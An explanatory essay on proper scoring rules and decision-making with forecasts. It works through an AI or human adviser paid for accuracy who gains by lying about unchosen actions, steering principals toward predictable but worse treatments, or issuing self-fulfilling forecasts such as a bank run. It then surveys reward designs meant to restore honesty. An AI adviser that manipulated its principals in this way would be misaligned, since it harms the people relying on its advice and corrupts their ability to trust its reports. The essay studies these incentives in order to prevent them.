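# When accurate AI forecasts make bad advice

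## What separates an accurate forecast from good advice?

A forecast gives the probability of one or more outcomes, such as a 30% chance of rain this afternoon or a 4% chance that a patient dies within the year. A recommendation names something to do. People making a decision usually want a recommendation, but an adviser, whether a human expert or an AI system, may have only a forecast. To turn the forecast into a recommendation, the adviser also has to know what the principal (the person or body making the decision) cares about. Decision theorists represent this as utility, a number for how good an outcome is for the principal. For each action, they multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability and add the results to get the action's expected utility. The standard rule is to choose the action with the highest expected utility.

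The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses the example of a long walk and an umbrella. Suppose the walker has these utilities:

| | Dry | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 8 | 6 |
| Leave it at home | 10 | 0 |

If the chance of rain is p, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 8 − 2p and leaving it has 10 − 10p. The two are equal at p = 25%. At 30%, taking it is worth 7.4 and leaving it 7.0, so the walker should take it. A second walker, who minds a soaking less and rates it 5 instead of 0, gets 8.5 from leaving the umbrella and should leave it. The same forecast is equally accurate for both walkers, so an adviser also needs to know which one is asking, and better meteorology would not provide that information.

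### Paying for honest probabilities

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, reported a standing complaint at the US Weather Bureau that the forecasts with the best scores might not be the most useful, and that forecasters could raise their scores by "hedging" instead of writing down what they thought. He wanted a scoring scheme that would not influence the forecaster in any undesirable way.

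A scheme of this kind is a scoring rule, a formula that pays a forecaster according to the stated probabilities and what then happened. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, write the two best-known rules as rewards, so that higher is better. If the forecaster states probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on for the possible outcomes, and outcome i occurs, the rewards are:

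- Brier score: 2qᵢ − (q₁² + q₂² + …) − 1
- Log score: log qᵢ

Both scores reach their maximum of 0 when the forecaster gave a probability of 100% to the outcome that happened. With only two outcomes, rain and no rain, the Brier score simplifies to −2(1 − qᵢ)².

If a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 70% and says so, her quadratic score is −0.18 if it rains and −0.98 if it does not, so she expects −0.42 on average. Stating either 90% or 50% would lower her expected score to −0.50. In general, stating q while believing p lowers her expected score by 2(q − p)², which is zero only when q equals p. Under the log score (with natural logarithms), she expects −0.61 if she states 70% and −0.76 if she states 90%. If she claims certainty and is wrong, the log score's penalty is infinite.

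A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get the highest expected score by stating their true probabilities. Many natural-looking rules are not proper. For example, a rule could score a forecaster by the probability she gave to whatever happened. If she believes an event is 70% likely, she expects to score 0.58 by saying so, but 0.70 by falsely claiming 100%.

The argument for honesty assumes that the chance of rain stays at 70% whatever the forecaster announces. This is a safe assumption for rain. It matters because an honest forecaster's expected score depends on the event's probability. It is −0.42 for an event with a 70% chance and −0.18 for one with a 90% chance, so she does better where the weather is more predictable, but her forecasts cannot make it more predictable.

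Scoring rules that encourage forecasters to report what they believe can also be used to train models, a use Brier did not have in mind. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) point out in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that choosing a model to get the best log score on a body of data is the same as maximum likelihood, the most popular way of fitting a probability model.

### What a score measures, and for whom

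Calibration means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 30% of the cases given a 30% chance occur. Discrimination is how well a model ranks cases that have the outcome above those that don't. It is usually measured by the AUC, which is 0.5 for chance and 1 for a perfect ranking. A forecaster can have either without the other. Someone who gives the local average chance of rain every day is calibrated but doesn't discriminate at all. In 85 rain forecasts that Brier tabulated, rain became steadily more frequent as the stated probability rose, so the forecasters could tell wetter occasions from drier ones. But they were poorly calibrated, because it rained only half the time when they stated 80% or more.

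A proper score combines calibration and discrimination. Waghmare and Ziegel and *Calibration in Context* (2026) both treat the score as a penalty, where lower is better, and write its average as miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty. Discrimination is the improvement that comes from telling cases apart, and uncertainty is the penalty for stating the overall average every time. In a small example from Brier's paper, ten forecasts received a penalty of 0.19, and it rained on three of the ten occasions. Stating 30% every time would have given a penalty of 0.42, so discrimination minus miscalibration was 0.23.

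How much of that 0.23 matters to a particular walker depends on the probability at which they would act. Many yes-or-no decisions come down to a threshold like this, such as the 25% at which our first walker picks up the umbrella. Gneiting and Raftery describe a result by the statistician Mark Schervish showing that a proper score for a yes-or-no event is in effect a weighted average over all possible thresholds. The Brier score weights them equally, even though the walker has only one.

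A forecaster with a better score can give worse advice. Suppose that the true chance of rain on cloudy days is 40%, and that one forecaster states 20% on those days while a rival states 80%. Their errors worsen their Brier scores by an average of 0.08 and 0.32 respectively. But the walker's threshold for taking an umbrella lies between 20% and 40%. A walker who trusts the more accurate forecaster therefore leaves the umbrella at home and has an expected utility of 6.0, against 7.2 from trusting the rival. A walker who had kept a record of the more accurate forecaster's predictions would know to read 20% as 40%, and would lose nothing. Waghmare and Ziegel note that different proper rules rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, and that statisticians have built rules to match a particular decision maker's utility.

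The expert and the principal each have their own utility. *Heckerthoughts* (2023) presents the expert as a decision maker too, who chooses what to report and whose utility is a proper scoring rule. The umbrella table gives the principal's utility, which has no bearing on whether the scoring rule is proper.

### Umbrellas and rain dances

*Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) compares two decisions that data on rain could help with. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs to know only whether rain is likely, because umbrellas do not affect the weather. A policymaker deciding whether to pay for a rain dance during a drought needs to know whether the dance would cause rain.

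They put the contrast into one equation. Let X be the action, Y the outcome (rain) and π the payoff, which depends on both. The effect on the payoff of doing a little more of X is

dπ/dX = ∂π/∂X + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X)

The first term is the direct benefit of the action at a given level of rain. An umbrella is valuable in a downpour and a burden in sunshine, so estimating this term requires predicting Y. The second term contains the causal effect, ∂Y/∂X, which is how much the action changes the outcome with all else held fixed. Carrying an umbrella has no effect on the rain, so that decision depends only on the prediction. For the rain dance, the first term is zero because nobody in the example dances for its own sake, and the decision depends only on the causal effect. Most real choices involve both terms.

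Kleinberg and colleagues thought that economists had neglected the umbrella kind, and they offered hip and knee replacement as an example. The operation costs about $15,000 and recovery takes months, so a patient who dies soon afterwards goes through the pain but gets little of the benefit. Among 98,090 patients on Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, who had a joint replaced in 2010, 4.2% died between one and twelve months later. The researchers fitted a model to two thirds of these patients and tested it on the rest. Among the 1% the model ranked as riskiest, the death rate was more than ten times the average (they give 43.5% in their table and 56% in their text). They then simulated reassigning operations from the riskiest tenth to other eligible patients at lower risk. Across Medicare, this would avert 10,512 futile operations a year and free $158 million for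 patients who would benefit, though 38,533 people who would have survived the year would have to wait.

It is a good case for prediction, but the researchers still had to address the causal question. They left out deaths in the first month because the surgery might have caused some of them. They also considered whether the riskiest patients might gain the most, and found that signs of need, such as physiotherapy and joint injections, did not vary much with predicted risk. A forecast of death was enough to act on because they had first argued that the second term was small.

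### What free information is worth

If forecasts can be irrelevant to a decision, is it always wise to look at them? *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) retells a related puzzle that the philosopher A. J. Ayer raised in 1957. One person knows only that the champion jockey will ride a certain horse, and another knows that and much more. Each can work out a correct probability that the horse will win from what they know. The puzzle is why it is better to bet using the second person's probability.

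In a three-page note in 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information cannot lower the expected utility of someone who uses it rationally, and that it raises it whenever it might change what they do. The first walker, for example, knows only the 30% average, so they take the umbrella, with an expected utility of 7.4. A free forecast would say either 50% or 10%, with equal chance. At 50% the walker's best choice is to take the umbrella, which gives 7.0, and at 10% it is to leave it, which gives 9.0. The average is 8.0, so before seeing the forecast, the walker can expect to gain 0.6 from it.

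The proof generalises this. Write e for a possible piece of information and a for an action:

Σₑ P(e) × maxₐ EU(a given e) ≥ maxₐ Σₑ P(e) × EU(a given e)

The person picks the best action for each e on the left side, but must pick a single action for every e on the right. Someone who can choose separately can still choose the same action each time, so the left side can never be smaller. The two sides are equal when the same action is best for every e. For example, a forecast that will be either 34% or 26% carries more information than a flat 30%, but the extra information doesn't help this walker, who takes the umbrella either way.

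Good's theorem is about expected results, calculated with the person's own probabilities. The walker still gets soaked on one in ten of the days with a 10% forecast, and would have been better off not knowing the forecast on those days. The proof also depends on conditions that Skyrms spells out in *The Value of Knowledge*. Looking must not change what is being looked at. Skyrms's counterexample is the comedian Lou Costello, who lights a match to make sure it is dry. The person must also revise their probabilities correctly, then take the best action, and be sure in advance that they will do both. Bradley and Steele add in *Can free evidence be bad?* that the theorem does not carry over to people whose probabilities are imprecise, at least under the plausible theories of how such people should decide.

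Skyrms describes another exception, which applies directly to forecasts about actions. Good's theory assumes that the state of the world does not depend on what one chooses. Some philosophers instead value an action by conditional forecasts, P(outcome | action), the probability of an outcome given that one takes the action. They count the action as evidence even where it has no influence, and the theorem fails for them. In Skyrms's example, a psychologist has put $1,000,000 in a closed box only if she predicted that you would take that box alone and leave a visible $1,000 behind. She offers you a free look inside. Someone who values actions by conditional forecasts will refuse, because they know they would take both the box and the $1,000 after looking, and being a person who takes both is evidence that the $1,000,000 is not there.

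### When accurate forecasts can be relied on to help

A free, accurate forecast should leave the person who receives it no worse off on average. When the adviser is an AI system, this depends on three conditions: the adviser gains nothing by steering the person's choice, the forecast is about what the action causes, and the person acts well on the forecast.

Weather forecasters meet the condition on steering because their forecasts don't change the weather. An adviser whose forecasts influence what the principal does also influences which event is scored, so if it is rewarded for accuracy, it may score better by favouring actions whose results are easy to predict. A principal who knew exactly how the reward worked could allow for this, as the walker with a record allowed for the forecaster who said 20% and meant 40%, but one who takes the stated probabilities at face value cannot.

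A forecast can be accurate without identifying causes, but good advice depends on what an action will cause. It rains more often on days when people carry umbrellas, so a forecast based on umbrellas can be correct, but leaving the umbrella at home will not prevent rain. In medicine the mistake is harder to spot. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows formally how models that predict patients' outcomes well can do harm once doctors use them to choose treatments. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, find a similar gap in courts, schools and welfare offices, where developers mostly test systems for predictive accuracy and are seldom held responsible for whether the systems improve people's lives.

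A small mistake in acting on a forecast can undo its benefit. Suppose the walker, who used to take the umbrella every day, starts to consult the free forecast and treats any chance of rain up to 50% as "probably dry". The walker now leaves the umbrella at home whether the forecast is 10% or 50%. Expected utility drops from 7.4 to 7.0, even though every forecast was calibrated.

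## Why does a reward for accuracy favour actions with predictable outcomes?

Even under a proper scoring rule, an honest forecaster scores higher, on average, on predictable events than on unpredictable ones. Weather forecasters can't exploit this, but an adviser who influences what the principal does can, because that influence gives the adviser some choice over which event to forecast.

In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study a simple case in which a principal asks an expert to recommend an action and forecast its outcome. The principal follows the recommendation, sees what happens, and pays the expert by a formula, called a decision scoring rule, that depends on the forecast and the outcome. Their example is a firm that hires a consultant before a major strategic decision. The firm can base the consultant's pay on how the chosen strategy turned out, but not on how the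 rejected strategies would have turned out, because nobody can observe that.

### What an honest forecast earns

Suppose the firm pays by the Brier rule. Oesterheld and Conitzer leave off the final −1, so that a perfect forecast earns 1 instead of 0. If the expert gives probabilities p₁ to pₘ for m possible outcomes, and outcome i occurs, the payment is

2pᵢ − (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₘ²)

An honest expert believes that outcome i has probability pᵢ. To find the expected payment, multiply each possible payment by its probability and add them up. The first term gives 2 × (p₁² + … + pₘ²), and the second takes one of those sums away again, which leaves

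p₁² + p₂² + … + pₘ²

The sum of the squared probabilities is 1 if one outcome is certain, and it falls to its lowest value, 1/m, if all m outcomes are equally likely. It is 0.5 for a fair coin and about 0.17 for a fair die. The sum is also the chance that two independent attempts at the same action would have the same outcome, so it is a reasonable measure of how predictable the action is. It does not depend on how good any of the outcomes are.

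In an extreme example from Oesterheld and Conitzer, the best action leads to any of m outcomes with equal probability, while another action is certain to lead to a bad outcome. Under the Brier rule, the expert's expected reward is 1/m for recommending the best action and 1 for recommending the bad one. With ten possible outcomes, the expected reward is ten times as high for the bad recommendation. The accompanying forecast is still honest, because misstating the probabilities would lower the expected reward.

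### Three treatments

A medical example shows which way the bias can go. Suppose that recovery has a utility of 1, survival with an impairment 0.5, and death 0, and that a doctor can choose among three treatments:

| | Recovered | Impaired | Dead | Expected utility | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Treatment B | 5% | 0% | 95% | 0.05 | 0.905 |
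| Treatment C | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.5 | 1 |

If only treatments A and B are available, an adviser maximising its expected score recommends B, which kills 19 patients in 20. If C is also available, the adviser recommends C, which leaves every patient impaired but alive. A is the best choice in both cases, but the adviser never recommends it.

The reward favours a dangerous action only when that action has the more predictable result. The bias towards predictability can also help the patient. A treatment that cured 95% of patients and killed the rest would score 0.905, the same as B, and the adviser would rightly prefer it to A. The scores match because the Brier rule is symmetric, meaning that swapping the labels on the outcomes doesn't change the score. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, explains that people still want symmetric rules because the principal doesn't have to work out in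 advance how much she values every possible outcome, which is a notoriously hard part of instructing an AI system.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) raises the same worry about AI systems that predict the distant future. A system that maximised its accuracy would have a reason to steer the world towards states that are easy to predict, and "live humans are harder to predict than dead ones", as the paper puts it. Treatment C shows that the outcome of a cautious action can be just as predictable as a disaster. The paper also considers the objection that people would not carry out a plan with a catastrophic forecast. In its reply, the system would then look for futures that are predictable and also seem good to the people reading the forecast, who may judge a complicated future poorly.

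The same objection applies to the doctor example. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's model the principal always follows the recommendation, but a real doctor who hears "I recommend B, and it will probably kill the patient" will ask about the alternatives. She is more likely to accept C, because its forecast is accurate and not alarming, and gives her no hint that A would be better.

### Lying about the better action

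The problem remains even if the doctor asks for a conditional forecast for every treatment and then chooses for herself, as the computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2010. In their example, which Hudson retells, one action has a 50% chance of success and another has a 25% chance. The adviser knows both chances and gives a forecast for each action. The principal takes the action with the higher stated chance, then pays the adviser by the log rule for the forecast about that action. She can't score the other forecast because she never finds out whether the other action would have succeeded.

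With base-10 logs, and 1 added to keep the scores positive, the adviser's choices are:

- **Honest about both.** The principal takes the first action, and the adviser expects 1 + log 0.5 = 0.699.
- **Says 20% for the first action and an honest 25% for the second.** The principal takes the second action, and the adviser expects 1 + 0.25 × log 0.25 + 0.75 × log 0.75 = 0.756.

Lying earns the adviser a higher reward but halves the principal's chance of success. The adviser isn't penalised for the false 20% forecast, because nobody takes the action it describes.

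Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, get the same result with the Brier rule. On the scale used for the treatments, the honest forecast scores 0.5 and the lie scores 0.625. They also describe a forecaster who finds traffic jams on Route A hard to predict. The forecaster announces a terrible jam there, which sends all the drivers to Route B, where traffic is easier to predict, and scores well for an accurate forecast about Route B.

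This kind of lie is hard to catch from the adviser's record. Over 100 decisions like Othman and Sandholm's, the adviser gives the chosen action a 25% chance of success each time, and it succeeds about 25 times. The forecasts that the principal can check are therefore well calibrated. She would need to try the first action a few times to discover that anything was wrong.

With two outcomes, success and failure, the expected Brier score of an honest forecast is ½ + 2(p − ½)², where p is the chance of success. The adviser therefore expects the highest score when the principal takes the action whose chance of success is furthest from 50%, whether above or below. That is the worse of two actions whenever their chances of success add up to less than 100%. If the chances are 70% and 20%, the expected scores are 0.58 and 0.68, so the adviser gains by lying to get the worse action chosen. If they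 are 70% and 40%, the expected scores are 0.58 and 0.52, and the adviser has no reason to lie.

A reward for accuracy therefore favours the best option when every option is more likely than not to succeed, and the worst when every option is more likely than not to fail. For example, a principal choosing among experimental drugs for a usually fatal disease, all of which will probably fail, would be advised to choose the one least likely to work.

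Paying for improvement instead of accuracy changes the temptation but does not remove it. The economist Robin Hanson proposed "decision markets", in which traders forecast the results of each possible action and earn money according to how much they improve on the previous forecast. The market cancels bets on actions the principal doesn't take. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company that will invest in either solar or wind power, depending on which has the higher chance of making a profit according to the market. The market's current forecast is a 2/3 chance for solar and a 2/5 chance for wind. The last trader knows that the forecast for wind is right but that solar's true chance is only 1/3.

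If the trader corrects only the solar forecast, the company chooses wind, and the trader earns nothing because they have not improved the wind forecast. If the trader also claims that wind has no chance of a profit, the company chooses solar, and the trader expects to earn 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast. The company's chance of a profit falls from 40% to 33%. This trader steers the company towards the action that the market was most wrong about, which is not necessarily the most predictable one.

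### Why changing the scoring rule doesn't help

Every strictly proper rule, including the Brier and log rules, favours predictable actions for the same reason that free information is valuable. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a patient gets treatment B or treatment C. An adviser who sees the coin can make a separate forecast for each treatment. One who doesn't see it has to forecast a blend of the two, with a 2.5% chance of recovery, 50% of impairment and 47.5% of death. Seeing the coin can't lower the adviser's expected score, because they could ignore it and forecast the blend anyway. This is Good's inequality again, with the score in place of utility. Under the Brier rule, the blend has an expected score of 0.48, while the separate forecasts average 0.95.

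Under a strictly proper scoring rule, the expected score of an honest forecast is a strictly convex function of the probabilities. Gneiting and Raftery base their account of proper scoring rules on this fact. An uncertain result therefore gives a lower expected score than the probability-weighted average of the scores its possible outcomes would give if each were certain. So for any action with an uncertain result, at least one outcome would give the adviser a higher score if it were guaranteed. An asymmetric rule could ensure that this outcome is a good one, but the principal would then have to build her own preferences into the reward.

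Under the log rule, the expected score of an honest forecast is minus the entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. Treatments A, B and C score −0.90, −0.20 and 0 (with natural logs), the same order as under the Brier rule. But the two rules sometimes rank actions differently. For example, an action with three possible outcomes, at 70%, 15% and 15%, scores higher than a 50–50 gamble under the Brier rule but lower under the log rule. Changing the rule can therefore change which action counts as more predictable, but the adviser is still rewarded for favouring predictable actions.

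An action's predictability also depends on what the adviser knows. Suppose two drugs each work for half of all patients, and a blood test shows whether a patient will respond to the first drug but gives no information about the second. If a patient will not respond to the first drug, an adviser rewarded by the Brier rule expects a score of 1 for recommending it, because its failure is certain, and 0.5 for recommending the second, which might work. A reward for accuracy can therefore favour familiar actions over untested ones, even when the familiar action is known to fail.

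It matters, too, how finely the forecast divides up the outcomes. Hudson, Sosis and Petrov (2026), in *Decision-Relevant Predictions*, describe a principal who has to decide whether to replace an old software system. She assigns utilities of 10, 9, 5 and 0 to exceeding the target, meeting it, a minor failure and a major failure. The chances of these are 5%, 65%, 25% and 5% with the old system, and 45%, 30%, 5% and 20% with the new one. Keeping the old system is slightly better, with an expected utility of 7.6 against 7.45. The expected Brier scores depend on which outcomes the principal asks about:

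| Outcomes in the forecast | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.49 | 0.335 |
| Target met or exceeded, minor failure, major failure | 0.555 | 0.605 |
| Target met or exceeded, any failure | 0.58 | 0.625 |

An adviser rewarded under the Brier rule would recommend the old system if the forecast covers all four outcomes, but the new one if it merges the two kinds of success. Merging them hides the new system's main source of uncertainty, which is whether it will exceed the target or only meet it. Hudson and colleagues use the example to show that grouping outcomes can also mislead the principal. If she splits the probability of a merged outcome evenly between its parts, she still correctly chooses the old system with three outcomes, but switches to the new one with two. With three outcomes, then, she could choose correctly from honest forecasts, but the adviser would still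 gain by recommending the new system.

### What the argument needs

The argument requires that the adviser's report affects what happens, that the principal scores only the forecast for the action she takes, and that the adviser, when choosing its report, considers how her choice will affect its score.

The early theorists ruled out the first condition. Boeken and colleagues cite John McCarthy, who stated in a 1956 paper his assumption that neither the forecaster nor the client can influence the predicted event. When that assumption fails, problems can arise even if no principal asks for advice. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) imagine a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers decide whether to withdraw their money partly based on the forecast, so it is a performative prediction,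 meaning one that affects the outcome it predicts.

In their formula for how readers respond, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% make themselves accurate. The Brier rule gives the 10% and 90% forecasts an average score of 0.82, and the 60% forecast 0.52. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no strictly proper rule gives its highest score to a self-fulfilling forecast that lies between two others. Here the AI scores highest, 0.892 on average, by announcing that a run is certain, which makes a run 94.6% likely. The reward for accuracy would therefore almost certainly cause a bank run, through a forecast that is not quite accurate. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also finds that proper rules can reward experts for manipulating the world in this way.

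The second condition holds in medicine because a patient can't go back and try the other treatment. It doesn't hold for some financial advice. If an adviser compares two shares, the client can look up both prices later and score both forecasts, whichever share she bought. If Othman and Sandholm's principal could have scored both forecasts with the Brier rule, the adviser would have earned a total of 1.125 for honesty and 0.18 less for saying 20% instead of 50%. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) traces the reward's failure to the usual case, in which the principal always follows the advice and sees only the result of the chosen action. The adviser's report then determines which data the principal will use to judge it. Researchers have designed rewards that remove the incentive to steer the principal's choice, with various drawbacks for the principal.

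The third condition concerns the adviser's motives. An adviser who tries to get each conditional forecast right, without considering which one the principal will score, has no reason to lie in any of these examples. Human consultants can presumably work out that their bonus depends on the forecast that gets scored. Whether an AI system would act on this depends on what its training has taught it to do, which has to be tested by experiment. *Conditioning Predictive Models* does not assume that AI models will generally try to maximise their accuracy. A model that learns only from historical data has never affected the events it was predicting, so its training has neither rewarded it for steering them nor taught it not to.

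## Can a reward be designed that makes the advice honest?

Researchers have found several ways to reward an adviser for honesty even though the principal sees only the result of the action she takes. Depending on the method, she may have to say which outcomes she wants, sometimes take bad actions, do without part of the forecast, or find a second adviser.

### Saying which outcome is good

Othman and Sandholm proved that if the principal takes the action with the highest stated chance of success, no symmetric scoring rule can make the adviser honest. A short version of the argument goes as follows:

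1. Under a symmetric rule, an honest forecast of 30% has the same expected score as an honest forecast of 70%.
2. To make the adviser honest about the action the principal takes, the rule has to be strictly proper, so the expected score is strictly convex. A strictly convex curve that has the same height at 30% and 70% is lower everywhere in between.
3. If two actions have a 60% and a 30% chance of success, the adviser therefore expects a higher score when the principal takes the worse one. It can bring this about by stating 20% for the better action, a forecast that she will never score.

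The way out is to give up symmetry. Othman and Sandholm offer a rule that pays an adviser who stated p for the chosen action

- 1 − (1 − p)² if the action succeeds
- −p² if it fails

If p is the true chance of success, the adviser expects

p × [1 − (1 − p)²] − (1 − p) × p² = p²

If the adviser states q instead of the true chance p, its expected reward falls by (q − p)², so it does best to be honest about the chosen action. The expected reward for honesty is p², which rises with p, so the adviser also does best when the principal chooses the action most likely to succeed. In the paper's example, where the two actions have chances of 50% and 25%, honesty earns 0.25, and lying to get the worse action chosen earns 0.0625.

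The principal has to specify which outcome counts as success, which is easy with two outcomes but harder with twenty. The payment also depends heavily on how good the options are. An adviser whose best option has a 10% chance of success expects to earn only 0.01, however much skill went into finding it, so the principal may need to add a fixed fee. The rule also rewards accuracy only for the chosen action. An adviser who forecasts 50% for that action and 0% for the alternative earns as much as one who forecasts 50% and 25%, so the principal takes the right action without learning how good the alternative was.

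### Taking every action some of the time

A principal may want honest forecasts for all her options, perhaps because she will face the same choice again. Chen and colleagues proved that when several experts forecast in a decision market, she can get them only if she gives every action some chance of being chosen. Suppose the company choosing between solar and wind power will certainly not choose wind. Two experts who agree about solar but disagree about wind then expect the same payment for any given report. The same report is therefore best for both, so the reward can't give each a reason to state their own belief about wind. With a single expert there are exceptions, but Chen and colleagues think these are unlikely to be useful in practice.

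Randomising isn't enough by itself, because the adviser would still care most about the forecasts that the principal is most likely to score. She has to correct for this by dividing each score by the probability of the action. If she takes action a with probability φ(a), and the adviser's forecast for that action has an expected score of S(a), the adviser expects

Σₐ φ(a) × S(a)/φ(a) = Σₐ S(a)

The probabilities cancel, so the adviser expects the same total as if the principal had tried every action and scored every forecast. It therefore gains nothing by influencing her choice. Chen and colleagues compare the principal to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. If students know which questions the assistant is likely to pick, they will neglect the others. If the assistant might pick any question and gives more weight to the less likely ones, students will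 prepare equally for all of them.

In the example with chances of 50% and 25%, suppose the principal takes the action with the higher stated chance 99% of the time and the other action 1% of the time. Under the Brier rule, an honest adviser then earns as much on average as if she scored both forecasts, but the payments vary much more. In 99 cases out of 100, the adviser receives about 0.5. In the remaining case, the principal multiplies the score by 100, so the adviser receives 87.5 if the action fails, as it probably will, and has to pay 12.5 if it succeeds. The standard deviation, a measure of how far payments typically fall from their average, is 7.5, compared with 2.2 if the principal took the worse action 10% of the time. The less often she takes the worse action, the more the payments vary.

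Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, prove that the most the principal might have to pay grows without limit as the probability of any action approaches zero. Her budget therefore sets a minimum probability for each action. If the largest possible payment for an action is $1,000 before the correction, and she can afford $50,000, she must take it at least 2% of the time. If the minimum probabilities add up to more than 100%, she can't afford the scheme. Wang (2020), in *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules*, describes a form of insurance that would pass the risk from the market's creator to a third party. This insurance would help with erratic payments, but the principal would still sometimes have to take bad actions.

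The harm from sometimes taking a worse action depends on how bad that action is. If two actions have a 50% and a 25% chance of success, taking the worse one 1% of the time lowers the principal's chance of success by a quarter of a percentage point. But in the example of the three treatments from the previous section, a doctor who gave treatment B to 1% of her 10,000 patients would expect 95 of those 100 to die, compared with 10 under treatment A. No doctor would do this to keep an adviser honest, and an adviser who knows that she won't has no reason to be honest about B. Chen and colleagues concede this point with the example of a manager who would have to risk hiring the slower of two software developers, which they call "simply not credible behavior".

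Hudson adds two practical objections. The correction requires the exact probabilities with which the principal chooses, and a human principal may not know them. If the adviser is an AI system in training, a very small probability is useful only with a very large amount of data, because the system learns only from tests that actually happen.

The principal gives up the least under this scheme when she was going to randomise anyway, as in a clinical trial that assigns patients to treatments at random. Chen and colleagues note that she can also read the forecasts before choosing the probabilities, as long as every probability is above zero and the experts expect her to correct the scores accordingly.

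### Paying in shares of the result

Oesterheld and Conitzer start from the idea that a firm can get good advice from a consultant by giving the consultant shares. If each share pays $1 per unit of utility that the firm obtains, the consultant earns most by recommending the action with the highest expected utility. A fixed gift of shares gives the consultant no reason to reveal how high that expected utility is, but the firm can create one by offering to sell shares at rising prices.

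The simplest such rule has the adviser report m, the expected utility of the recommended action. The principal follows the recommendation, obtains utility y, and pays

m × y − m²/2

In effect, the adviser buys m shares. The price starts at zero and rises steadily as the adviser buys, reaching m for the last fraction of a share, so the total cost is m²/2. An adviser who believes a share is worth 0.75 should keep buying until the price reaches 0.75. Stopping earlier would miss profitable purchases, and buying more would mean paying more than the shares are worth. The principal can therefore read the adviser's estimate from the number of shares it buys.

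If the true expected utility is μ, an honest adviser expects to earn μ²/2, and reporting m instead lowers this by (m − μ)²/2. As long as utilities are not negative, μ²/2 rises with μ, so the adviser also wants to recommend the best action. For the three treatments, where recovery is worth 1, impairment 0.5 and death 0, an honest adviser would receive:

| | Report m | If recovered | If impaired | If dead | Expected payment |
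|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 0.75 | 0.469 | 0.094 | −0.281 | 0.281 |
| Treatment B | 0.05 | 0.049 | 0.024 | −0.001 | 0.001 |
| Treatment C | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 | −0.125 | 0.125 |

The adviser now recommends treatment A, which it never did under the Brier rule. Othman and Sandholm's asymmetric rule is a special case of this one. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, their rule gives exactly twice the reward.

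Other price schedules also work, as long as the price rises with the number of shares and doesn't depend on the recommended action. If shares were cheaper for some actions than for others, the adviser would have an incentive to recommend an action with cheap shares. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that, apart from some degenerate cases, every decision scoring rule that makes honesty the adviser's best strategy amounts to giving or selling it shares in this way.

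Their Theorem 3.1 shows a limit on what the principal can learn. The reward can give the adviser a strict reason to be honest about only the recommendation itself and the expected utility of the recommended action. It can't do so for, say, the chance of death or how widely the results vary.

A rule that rewards the adviser for getting every probability right can't also ensure that it recommends the best treatment. Under such a rule, the expected score of an honest forecast is strictly convex in the probabilities, so a blend of two different forecasts scores less than their average. Suppose treatment C leaves every patient impaired, treatment D cures half and kills the other half, and treatment E's results are an even blend of the two (25% recovered, 50% impaired, 25% dead). All three have an expected utility of 0.5, but at least one of C and D must score higher than E. Under the Brier rule,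 for example, C scores 1, D 0.5 and E 0.375. If E is then improved very slightly, it becomes the best of the three, but the adviser will still prefer to recommend a treatment that scores higher.

This gap is serious for a doctor. Treatment A kills 10% of patients. Under the share rule, an adviser could recommend it and correctly report an expected utility of 0.75, while claiming that half of patients recover, half are left impaired and none die. This false claim is consistent with 0.75, so it doesn't reduce the adviser's reward. The doctor would choose the right treatment but couldn't give her patient a reliable figure for the risk of death.

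Chen and colleagues studied which principals can get both a recommendation and a full forecast from one adviser. They show that a suitable reward exists if some strictly convex function of the probabilities ranks the actions in the same order as the principal does. With only two outcomes, the function p² does this, which is why Othman and Sandholm's rule makes the adviser honest about the probability as well as the choice. With three or more outcomes, no such function can match the ranking of a principal who maximises expected utility. The Brier rule would suit a principal who cared only about predictability.

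Shares also restrict how the principal can use several experts. In an ordinary stock market, a pessimist can make money by short-selling, or betting that the price will fall. Oesterheld and Conitzer find that the principal has to forbid this in general, because an expert who profits from failure would gain by recommending a bad action. She also cannot pay experts according to how far they change her mind, as prediction markets do. If two pieces of evidence lead to the same expected utility, she has to pay the same for both, even if one overturned her decision and the other left it unchanged. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest instead setting an expert's pay by how much she would have given, in advance, to learn what that expert knows.

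### Scoring forecasters against each other

Hudson keeps the ordinary symmetric scoring rule and adds a second forecaster. Both give conditional forecasts for every action. The principal takes one action, scores both forecasts for it, and pays each forecaster the difference between their own score and the other's. With n forecasters, forecaster i receives

Sᵢ = s(pᵢ) − [sum of s(pⱼ) for all the others] / (n − 1)

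where pᵢ is forecaster i's forecast for the chosen action and s is a proper rule such as the Brier rule. The payments always add up to zero, so what one forecaster gains the others lose.

Rewarding each forecaster for the difference between its score and the other's removes the incentive to favor predictable actions. If the principal takes an action that is easy to predict, both forecasters score well and the difference is still zero. Each forecaster treats the other's score as fixed and can improve the difference only by being more accurate.

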